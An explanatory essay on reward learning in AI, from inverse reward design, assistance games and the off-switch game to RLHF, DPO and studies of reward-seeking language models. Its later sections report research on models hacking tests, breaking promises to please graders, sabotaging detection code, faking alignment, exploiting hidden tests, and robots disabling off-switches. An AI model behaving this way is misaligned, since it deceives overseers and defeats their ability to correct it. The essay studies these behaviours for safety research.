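Suppose the household robot's owner tests reward functions in a room with 8 units of dust and no vases. The owner can give +1 or −1 for each unit of dust removed, and −10, 0 or +10 for each broken vase, which makes six possible functions. The owner writes +1 for dust and doesn't mention vases, which sets the reward for breaking them to 0. The robot initially considers all six equally likely to be the true function, and $\beta$ is 1.

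In training, the robot removes all 8 units of dust if dust removal earns +1 and none if it earns −1. An owner who wants the dust gone would therefore choose one of the three +1 functions more than 99.9% of the time, but would have no reason to prefer any one of the three, since training has no vases to break. The robot ends up almost certain that its owner wants the dust gone, but still gives each attitude to vases a probability of about 1/3.

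Then the robot moves to a room with a vase. It can sweep straight through and remove 8 units of dust, or go round the vase and remove 6.

| Plan | Written function | Owner doesn't care about vases | Owner wants vases intact | Owner wants vases broken | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep through and break the vase | 8 | 8 | −2 | 18 | −2 |
| Go round the vase | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A robot that takes the written function literally breaks the vase. So does a robot that averages over its beliefs, because the two strong attitudes cancel and leave an average of 8. Uncertainty about the reward doesn't by itself make a robot careful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use *risk-averse planning*, in which the robot draws a sample of weights $\{w_i\}$ from its beliefs and picks the trajectory with the best worst case:

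$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

A sample of 50 functions will almost certainly include all three attitudes to vases, so the robot goes round. The sample also has a just under 2% chance of including an owner who wants the dust left alone, in which case the robot does nothing.

Worst-case planning also depends on which outcome scores zero. Suppose the program counts intact vases instead of broken ones, with possible weights of +10, 0 and −10. Sweeping through now earns 8 whatever the owner wants, while going round earns 6 plus one of those weights, or −4 at worst. The robot therefore breaks the vase, although nobody's preferences have changed. To prevent this, the robot has to measure reward against a reference point. If that point is the room as the robot found it, leaving the vase alone adds nothing and breaking it adds −10 at worst, so the robot once again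 goes round the vase.

This caution can also make the robot miss something good. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, points out in a newsletter that a risk-averse robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. Inverse reward design shows the robot what it doesn't know, but the robot still needs a way to find out. If it could ask its owner about the vase first, it would get 8, 6 or 18 depending on the answer, an average of about 10.7. Even the robot that averages over its beliefs would then ask, as long as asking reduced its reward by less than 2.7. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important.

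### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The comparison robot planned directly with the written reward function, and the researchers measured the share of runs in which each robot entered lava.

The task had four versions. In the simplest, the robot could recognise lava, but the designer had never needed to choose a weight for it. In another, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. Inverse reward design reduced visits to lava in both versions. With two sensors, the method accounted for the possibility that the designer could have put the same weights on either one, so the robot went to the target that both sensors recognised.

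The other two versions were more realistic because nothing in the robot's program identified lava. The robot saw each square as a list of 50 numbers whose typical values depended on the terrain. The designer wanted rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version the designer fitted a formula to 1,000 examples of these terrains, and in the other the designer trained a classifier to recognise them. With the formula, the robot again avoided lava that the designer had forgotten. Both robots did worse with the classifier, because it had to label each lava square as something familiar and sometimes chose the target.

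Inverse reward design can't recover a true reward function that the robot's prior beliefs exclude. It also assumes that designers' errors are random. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) describes a systematic error, in which people reward both their goal and whatever they believe will lead to it. Suppose an owner wrongly believes that only slow sweeping removes dust, and rewards slowness. Inverse reward design can discount this reward if sweeping slowly makes no difference in training. But if sweeping slowly makes the robot clean less, and the owner doesn't realize this because of the false belief, the robot may conclude that the owner likes slowness for its own sake.

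### A game with one hidden goal

In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell distinguishes the reward signal from the actual reward. The signal gives the machine information about how much actual reward it is collecting, and the machine should maximise the actual reward. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell contrasts this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the signal defines the objective. A Q-learning agent has no representation of that objective, so it can't consider whether the objective is wrong.

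Russell's distinction is the evidential reading with a person's preferences as the latent objective. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others, makes it precise as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an *assistance game*. The person knows a parameter $\theta$ that determines the reward. The robot doesn't know $\theta$, but has a prior belief about it and sees what the person does. Both players receive the same score:

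$$J(\pi^H, \pi^R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\Big]$$

Here $\pi^H$ and $\pi^R$ are the person's and the robot's policies, and $a^H_t$ and $a^R_t$ are their actions at step $t$. Because they share a score, the person gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although neither activity is rewarded directly. The robot doesn't have to observe the score. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a repeated version in which the robot does observe it but still can't tell what a different action would have earned.

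Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person acts as if the robot weren't there. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show how this assumption can fail, using an example in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already in place. The first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, and then the robot places the last one.

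Suppose the robot gives the first shape a probability of 1/4. A person working alone on that shape would always place a block at the side, while a person working on the second shape might start with either position. If the person places a block at the side, a robot that assumes they are acting alone raises its probability for the first shape to

$$\frac{1/4 \times 1}{1/4 \times 1 + 3/4 \times 1/2} = 0.4$$

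This is still below one half, so the robot puts its block on top and completes the second shape. If the person starts on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side and again completes the second shape. A person who wants the first shape therefore cannot get it. The same happens whenever the robot's initial probability for the first shape is below 1/3, even if the robot believes people never make mistakes.

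Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's alternative is a *pragmatic* robot, which assumes that people choose their actions partly to inform it. A person who wanted the second shape would do better to start on top, since that removes all doubt. A block at the side must therefore mean the first shape, and the robot completes it. This works from any initial belief that doesn't rule out either shape, and it costs the person nothing. But it depends on people behaving as the robot expects. If a quarter of people want the first shape, the team completes the right shape this often:

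| Robot | Person acts as if alone | Person acts to inform the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes the person acts as if alone | 75% | 75% |
| Assumes the person acts to inform it | 62.5% | 100% |

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the pragmatic robot is better even when its model of people is inaccurate, because it gives people more control over the result. That is a good reason if people can learn how the robot interprets them. The table shows what is lost if they don't. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that teaching a robot in the best way may be harder than demonstrating a task, because the teacher also has to think about how the robot learns.

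### Pushes, silence and tidy rooms

Robots can learn from many other things that people do. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats demonstrations, comparisons, pushes and switching the robot off as choices, which people often make without meaning to communicate. In each case, the robot considers what else the person could have done and assumes that they were more likely to choose better options. For example, someone comparing two trajectories chooses between them directly, while someone who pushes the robot chooses the path it takes after the push over the one it was on.

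Suppose the household robot is about to sweep through the vase, and its owner pushes it onto the path around it. If the owner's choices follow a Boltzmann distribution with $\beta = 1$, an owner who wants vases intact would almost always push. An owner who doesn't care about vases would push 12% of the time, and one who wants them broken would almost never push. The push raises the robot's probability that the owner wants vases intact from 1/3 to 0.89.

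Doing nothing can also be a choice. If the owner watches the robot approach the vase and doesn't intervene, the robot should conclude that the owner probably doesn't mind. If the owner is in another room, the same inaction means nothing, because the owner couldn't have pushed the robot. A robot that is wrong about what its owner could have done will draw the wrong conclusion, even if its model of how people choose is correct.

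The room itself is evidence too, because people have already arranged it to suit themselves. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past*, build on a 2019 method by Rohin Shah and others that infers preferences from a single observed state $s_0$. The method adds up the probability of every past trajectory $\tau$ that could have led there:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} p(\tau \mid \theta)$$

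Suppose a careless owner has a 5% chance of breaking the vase on any day, and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. After 30 days, the vase survives with probability 0.21 under the careless owner and 0.97 under the careful one. A robot that initially thought the two kinds of owner equally likely, and finds the vase intact, should be 82% sure that the owner is careful. If the vase arrived yesterday, the robot should be only 51% sure. The robot therefore needs to know something about the room's history as well as its present state.

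Adding up every possible past is feasible only in small worlds, so Lindner and colleagues trained networks to simulate backwards from the observed state. They then adjusted the reward until simulated people with that reward behaved as the reconstructed past suggested. In some tests with simulated bodies, one state was enough to reproduce a skill, such as a cheetah balancing on its front leg. They acknowledge that the observed state can be poor evidence of what people want, as when Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it.

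### Whether the robot keeps deferring

A robot that is unsure of its goal can have a reason to let people switch it off. In the *off-switch game*, also by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or wait and let a person decide. Suppose the plan is worth either 4 or −6 to the person, and the person knows which.

| Robot's probability that the plan is good | Act now | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs one time in five |
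|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.98 |

The less certain robot waits for either person, but the more certain robot waits only for a person who never errs, because it expects a fallible person to stop good plans more often than bad ones. Its decision makes sense if the figure of 0.95 is accurate, but Ryan Carey objects that it may not be. An off switch is a last resort for when other safety measures have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the robot having accurate beliefs about its goal.

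Rohin Shah points out that the game ends once the person decides, but a real robot might do better to disable the switch, do nothing harmful, and watch until it understood why the person wanted to switch it off. Shah thinks this would be far from catastrophic, and that the really bad outcomes come from a robot that becomes confident in the wrong reward.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, raises a related problem called *fully updated deference*. An uncertain robot defers because it expects to learn something from the person's decision. Once it has learned everything it can, it maximises the average reward over the remaining possibilities. It then behaves like a robot with a fixed goal and has the same reasons to disable its off switch.

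Shah replies that this is a problem only if the robot's beliefs are wrong, since a robot that had correctly learned what people want would know that they don't want to be killed. The reply is sound, but it makes safety depend on the robot having learned well, and Carey's last resort is for cases where it hasn't. Russell answers that the robot should never assign any hypothesis zero probability, and should consider more complicated hypotheses when the simple ones explain its evidence badly. That helps if the robot's initial list lacked the true reward function, but not if the robot misunderstands people's mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that its wrong conclusions may then still fit people's behaviour perfectly, leaving no sign that it needs a new hypothesis.

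*The Specification Trap* (2025) questions whether there is anything for the robot to learn. Assistance games allow the robot to be unsure which utility function a person has, but not whether the person has one. If some of a person's values can't be compared, no $\theta$ is correct. This matters little for dust and vases, which most owners can rank, but more for a machine that advises someone on whether to put a career or a family first.

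### Larger games

For a long time, the main practical objection to assistance games was the amount of computation they require. To play one perfectly, the robot must plan over every belief it might come to hold and every state of the world. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this in games where each goal has its own distinguishing action and the person gives up nothing by choosing it. The robot can then identify the goal from one observation, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals and actions.

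Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, tackled a much larger game without that shortcut. Their assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, but only the person can see the plan. Each correct change to the blocks earns a reward of 1, and each wrong one earns −1. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work.

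A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this task. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. One neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next action, and a search procedure uses these predictions to compare possible moves. Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to predict what a builder would do next, and with the same assistant after further training to copy an expert helper. The table gives results with a simulated person.

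| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | House built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also copies an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that copied an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. Players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, when a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero removed the others.

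The simulated person was an important part of the design. Simulated builders that chose nearly optimal actions, with some random slips, predicted real players badly. After three minutes, one had finished 79% of the house, while real players had finished 25%. Builders trained only to imitate real players predicted them well but worked too slowly. The best assistants came from using a builder that combined imitation with planning, which finished 26% in three minutes. These results are evidence against relying on the Boltzmann model, which most of the methods in this section use to interpret people.

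The experiment also gave every player a complete plan, so the assumption that the person knows the goal held by design. It didn't test an assistant for someone who is still working out what they want.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. The messages in a conversation would be the actions, the user's task would be the hidden goal, and a second language model, given the task, would judge whether the conversation had completed it. The assistant would have an incentive to ask clarifying questions, and would gain nothing by persuading the user that unfinished work was done. But the judge's verdict would still be a reward signal, and it could be wrong.

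## Reward in the training of language models

Developers already train language models on verdicts of this kind. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. It first learns to predict a large body of existing writing, and developers then use reinforcement learning to change how it answers. In the simplest setting, the prompt $x$ is the state, the answer $y$ is the action, and the network's probabilities $\pi(y \mid x)$ are its policy.

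The network's input is normally the prompt and the text it has written so far, without the reward. A separate training program receives the reward and uses it to adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The question of who infers the reward and who receives it therefore has to be answered separately for the developers, the training program and the network.

### A reward model learned from comparisons

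Most people can't write a rule for what makes an answer good, but they can usually say which of two answers is better. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers collect such comparisons and use them to train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how people would score an answer. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\exp(r(x, y_1))}{\exp(r(x, y_1)) + \exp(r(x, y_2))}$$

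This is a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options, with $\beta = 1$. Developers adjust the reward model $r$ to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If 73% of people prefer one answer to the other, the two rewards should differ by 1. They could be 3 and 2, or 103 and 102, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes none of the comparisons.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, treat this kind of training as inverse reinforcement learning. The developers then freeze the reward model, and the training program uses its scores to improve the policy. The program maximises

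$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy before this stage. The second term penalises the new policy for moving away from the old one, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\lambda}\right)$$

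where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the old policy gives each a probability of 1/2, their rewards differ by 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of the better answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4, so its probability rises to 88%.

The developers infer the reward from people's preferences, and the training program takes it as given. The program gets one number per answer, without any measure of how uncertain the inference was. If people preferred longer answers because these looked more thorough, the reward model may simply have learned to score length, and the program will make answers longer. A robot in an assistance game would still be uncertain about what the person wanted and could ask, whereas the training program contains no hypotheses about what the reward leaves out.

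### Preferences without a reward model

*Direct preference optimisation*, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. It starts by solving the last formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so that term cancels and leaves

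$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\lambda \log\frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \lambda \log\frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Developers can now adjust the policy itself until it makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the example, the policy that raises the better answer from 50% to 88% gives a difference of 0.5 × 2 = 1 inside the brackets, and $\sigma(1)$ is 73%, which matches what people chose.

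No part of direct preference optimisation sends or receives a reward. A reward can still be calculated from the finished policy, but only up to an unknown amount for each prompt, much like the free function of the state in Cao and colleagues' theorem. Given the same comparisons, a policy flexible enough to fit them and perfect optimisation, the method produces the same policy as training with a separate reward model, so a separate reward is one way to organise the calculation. In practice the results can differ, because a reward model can also score new answers that the policy generates during training, while direct preference optimisation learns only from the recorded ones.

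Murthy and colleagues compared direct preference optimisation with PPO, a standard algorithm that uses a reward model. They trained two base models on two sets of feedback with each method. Each trained model then chose what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's disappointing cake. From these choices, the researchers estimated how much weight the model gave to being informative, being kind, and seeming to strike a particular balance between the two. Most of the change in these weights came in the first quarter of training. The base model appeared to matter more than either the feedback or the method. This is one narrow test of politeness, but other experiments also suggest that the effect of a reward depends heavily on what the network has already learned.

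### Automatic checks of answers

In mathematics and programming, a short program can often check an answer. It might give a reward of 1 if the final number is correct or the code passes a set of tests, and 0 otherwise. This is close to the textbook picture, since the rule is outside the network and nobody has to infer it from people's choices. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a family of Chinese models, says that its developers trained the previous version's agents partly with *outcome supervision*, which scores the result of a task rather than the steps towards it.

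One common algorithm, GRPO, has the network answer the same prompt several times and compares the rewards within the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

The *advantage* $A_i$ determines whether the program makes answer $i$ more or less likely. If one of four answers passes, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. If all four pass, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the network learns nothing from the group. The effect of a reward of 1 therefore depends on the rewards given to the other answers in the group.

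### Rewards from the model's own answers

Developers can also train a model with no outside check on its answers. One method has the model answer a question many times and rewards the answers that agree with the most common one. Another rewards the model for confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigns to its own answers. Both are constructed rewards, computed from the learner's own outputs.

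A majority vote can be informative even when most of the answers are wrong. If a model finds the right answer 40% of the time and its mistakes are spread over many numbers, the most common answer will usually be right. But if the model tends to make one particular mistake, that mistake may win the vote, and training will then make it more frequent.

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues tested how much the content of the reward matters. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and measured how much each improved its score on 500 problems.

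| What earned a reward | Improvement in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 |
| Putting the final answer in a box | 13.8 |

A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from it. Shao and colleagues point to the model's existing habit of solving problems by writing out computer code, even though it couldn't run the code. The model did better with this method, and training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even when the rewards were random. Models from other families gained little from random or incorrect rewards, and some got worse.

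Shao and colleagues traced the improvement from random rewards to a limit in the algorithm on how far one update can change the probability of each piece of text. Random rewards push each answer up as often as down, but the limit treats likely and unlikely text differently, so the updates did not cancel out and on average favoured text the model was already likely to write. When they removed the limit, the improvement largely disappeared.

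Some of the skill may have been memory. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues showed the same model the first 60% of each test problem, and it completed the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, so it had probably seen many of the problems before. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement. Reward can therefore bring out a skill or a memory that is already there, but accurate rewards may also teach something new.

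### Reward as an update

The random reward changed what the model did, even though it is a poor candidate for an aim and no evidence of what anybody wants. This fits the alignment researcher Alex Turner's 2022 argument that reward is an input to the procedure that changes the agent, and not in general what a trained agent tries to get.

A basic policy-gradient method changes the network's weights $\theta$ after each answer by

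$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the answer more likely, and the advantage $A$ sets how far to move and whether to move in that direction or the opposite one. Nothing in the formula gives the network a representation of reward or a desire for it.

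In Turner's example, a person trains an AI to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a reward button whenever it does so. Each press strengthens whatever in the network led the AI to notice the rubbish and pick it up. Later the AI learns what the button does and could press it itself, but Turner sees no reason to expect that it would. The training strengthened thoughts about rubbish, not about buttons. Pressing the button would only make the AI more inclined to press it again, so if the AI cares about tidying, it has a reason not to press it.

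The household robot covered its sensor because Q-learning with enough exploration is certain to find the policy with the highest return. Turner replies that this guarantee requires the agent to keep trying everything. A person doesn't become addicted to a drug on another continent just because it would be very rewarding, and a robot that has never dropped a cloth over its sensor has received no reward for doing so. Turner accepts that an agent could come to care about reward. If someone chooses pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that way of thinking too. Turner claims that this is one possible result of training, and that people had treated it as the default.

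Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that training searches for policies that earn high reward. Once a system understands its situation well, "do what I expect to be rewarded" will earn more than "complete the task" wherever the two differ, so training should favour it. Limited exploration would protect the intended goal only if reward matched task completion almost perfectly in practice. The objection is strong for language models because they are trained on text about reinforcement learning before they undergo it, so they don't need to discover the idea of a grader through exploration.

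Steven Byrnes took a middle position. Early in training, reward and task completion may go together so closely that the agent could come to want either one, or both. Byrnes would therefore say that agents won't *necessarily* try to maximise reward. Richard Ngo argued that intelligent agents will think about reward anyway, if only as a means to other ends, and that people can come to value a means for its own sake. Others said the point wasn't new, since a 2019 paper on learned optimisation had already distinguished the objective used in training from the objective a trained system pursues.

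Turner later narrowed the argument. In November 2022 Turner withdrew the statement that reward always strengthens the computations that came before it, and said instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. A note from 2023 limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world, such as PPO. Turner had already exempted agents that plan for maximum reward because of their design rather than their training. The argument is therefore compatible with Everitt and Hutter's theorem, which is about an agent that maximises expected reward by definition.

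Turner also said that nobody understood well how a pattern of rewards produces a way of thinking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) tries to make part of this measurable by formally describing which training pressures make a given trait more common. If this description works for traits such as a tendency to please the grader, researchers could test Turner's and Christiano's predictions during a training run instead of arguing about them beforehand.

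### Whether trained models follow the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether models act on beliefs about what earns reward. It defines a model as *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its *grader*, the process that scores its outputs, will reward. A model that tries to help users and one that tries to score well with the grader behave identically as long as the grader rewards helpfulness, so the researchers had to change the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards to tell the two apart.

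To test whether a model follows its grader's preferences or its users', researchers trained copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are swapped. If both copies write code in the style their documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. The documents have to describe both parties because, when they described only one, models often attributed that party's preference to everyone else.

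In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needed that tool to finish its task. The researchers used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
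|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. If the late version had simply absorbed the documents better, its response to other authorities would also have increased. In a larger set of tests on coding style, the grader's average influence rose during training, while results for conflicts between users, leaders and EU law changed comparatively little.

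Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to edit the tests they were supposed to pass. On one style of code, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to edit tests.

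These results weaken Turner's expectation that the reward-seeking hypothesis deserved little attention. They don't contradict the narrower claim that reward *need not* become the aim, since the early version of o3 was much less sensitive to the grader. Nor do they show that the late version wanted reward for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers a model that pleases its grader to protect some other goal. Their evidence about change during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The invented documents may also have had side effects. For example, the early version broke its promise much more often before it read either set.

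The late version's behaviour is also hard to reconcile with the evidential reading, at least if the latent objective is what the developers want. The documents described the grader as rewarding something the developers opposed, so an agent that used the grader's verdict only to learn the developers' wishes would have ignored the verdict and kept its promise. The model doesn't fit the textbook picture either, because it never observes its reward and has to infer the grader's verdict from the task, its memory of the documents and other clues.

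### The same reward under different instructions

In an experiment Anthropic published in November 2025, telling a network what its reward meant made a large difference, which it should not have done if the network merely responded to the size of the reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used invented documents or hints in the prompt to teach a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending the program before any test could fail. They then trained the model on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to this kind of cheating.

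The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour also got worse in areas unrelated to passing tests. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, half of its answers included private reasoning about pretending to share its developers' aims. The spread of bad behaviour from one narrow area to many others is called *emergent misalignment*. Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

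The researchers then repeated the training but told the model in the prompt that cheating was acceptable, for instance because it would help them find flaws in their tests. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time and received the same rewards for it, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This method is called *inoculation prompting*.

Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) repeated the comparison with an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems and altered the tests so that honest solutions would fail. A model could pass by ending the program early or writing code that recognised each test and returned the expected result. In a new condition, they trained some models on about 56,000 invented documents before any reinforcement learning. The documents presented reward hacking as useful to developers and compatible with good behaviour.

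| How the model learned that cheating was acceptable | Misalignment score after learning to cheat |
|---|---|
| It didn't | 0.25–0.36 |
| A line in the prompt during training | About the same as for models that never cheated |
| Documents it read before training | 0.37–0.55 |

The score averages ten measures, including whether the model would use blackmail to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague to gain influence. The ranges show the lowest and highest scores from four or five training runs. The documents led the models to defend reward hacking in conversation, even when challenged, and to approve of their own cheating more than the original model did. But after learning to cheat, these models behaved worse than models that had read none of the documents.

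Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misalignment behind triggers in the context, so a model may pass ordinary tests and still behave badly when a trigger appears.

### Inference or context

Inoculation could be described as inference. On this account, a model rewarded for cheating has to work out what kind of behaviour its trainers want, or what kind of agent it is. The reward is evidence of an agent that breaks rules for gain if the extra line is absent, and of one that follows instructions if it is present. The line explains away the cheating, much as knowing about a built-in aversion to insects explains away disgust at a plate of ant larvae.

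A simpler account needs only the update formula. Training strengthens whatever in the network made an answer likely in its context. If the prompt already includes a line allowing cheating, the network can cheat by following the prompt, without having to change much in general. Later prompts without that line lack the cue that the network learned to respond to.

Three findings help to decide between these accounts.

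Inoculation also works when there is no reward for the model to interpret. In 2025 Tan and colleagues trained a model to imitate Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary prompts in English, but still in capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction made the Spanish less surprising, which left less for training to change.

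Jose and Stastny's documents also failed where a prompt succeeded. If the model interpreted its rewards in light of its beliefs, a firm belief that cheating was acceptable should have protected it. The simpler account can explain the difference. A prompt is present in training and absent afterwards, so it gives the network a cue that separates the two, whereas an implanted belief is present in both. But the belief may also have been too superficial to test the inference account properly, which is the explanation Jose and Stastny favour. They think that a few hundred million words or word fragments of new text changed what the model said without undoing the link between cheating and bad character that it had learned from far more text.

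Their other experiment is more favourable to inference. They had a model read about 19,000 documents saying that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences. Neither reading the documents nor learning to cheat had much effect by itself on how the model answered ethical questions, but a model that did both gave significantly more answers based on consequences. The same rewards for the same cheating had a different effect because of what the model had read about reward hackers. The model seems to have drawn a conclusion from two premises, although a learned association between cheating and a style of ethics would produce the same result.

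The experiments show that the effect of a reward depends on its context and on what the network has already learned. They don't show that the network keeps a belief about a hidden objective and revises it by weighing its rewards as evidence. A better test of this would be to tell the model after training that the rewards had been faulty. After learning about the additive, the diner could undo an earlier conclusion, but a policy-gradient update leaves only changed weights, with no record of which rewards changed them. These experiments all gave the explanation before or during training, so none tested whether a model could revise what it had already learned.

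### Models that reason about their grading

Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they act, and this reasoning sometimes mentions grading. Højmark and colleagues found explicit reasoning about graders in 30–32% of transcripts from the two o3 versions, on tests they designed to bring it out. In one case, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model chose an even number. Some models also search for the grading program and read it. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests.

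These inferences can be wrong. On OpenAI's alignment blog in March 2026, Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe how a model may correctly recognise a safety test in which it should refuse dangerous instructions, yet conclude that the test rewards following every instruction. A model that aims to please its grader would then follow the dangerous instructions because it was mistaken about the reward, even if the grader's rule was exactly what the developers wanted.

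What a model writes is also weak evidence about why it acts. Højmark and colleagues point out that the reasoning often doesn't lead clearly to the final action, and that a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it. They also describe evidence from inside the networks. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found internal patterns that represented the grader, and suppressing them changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. The suppression result is stronger evidence than a transcript because it shows that the representation helped to earn the reward.

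Some models also reason about how the reward will change them. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report that GLM-5.3 occasionally did this in ordinary tests that didn't mention training. It considered that a bad action might be reinforced and become more likely in future, and took this into account when deciding what to do. They call this *update-aware reasoning*, and their best guess is that it grew out of elaborate reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning.

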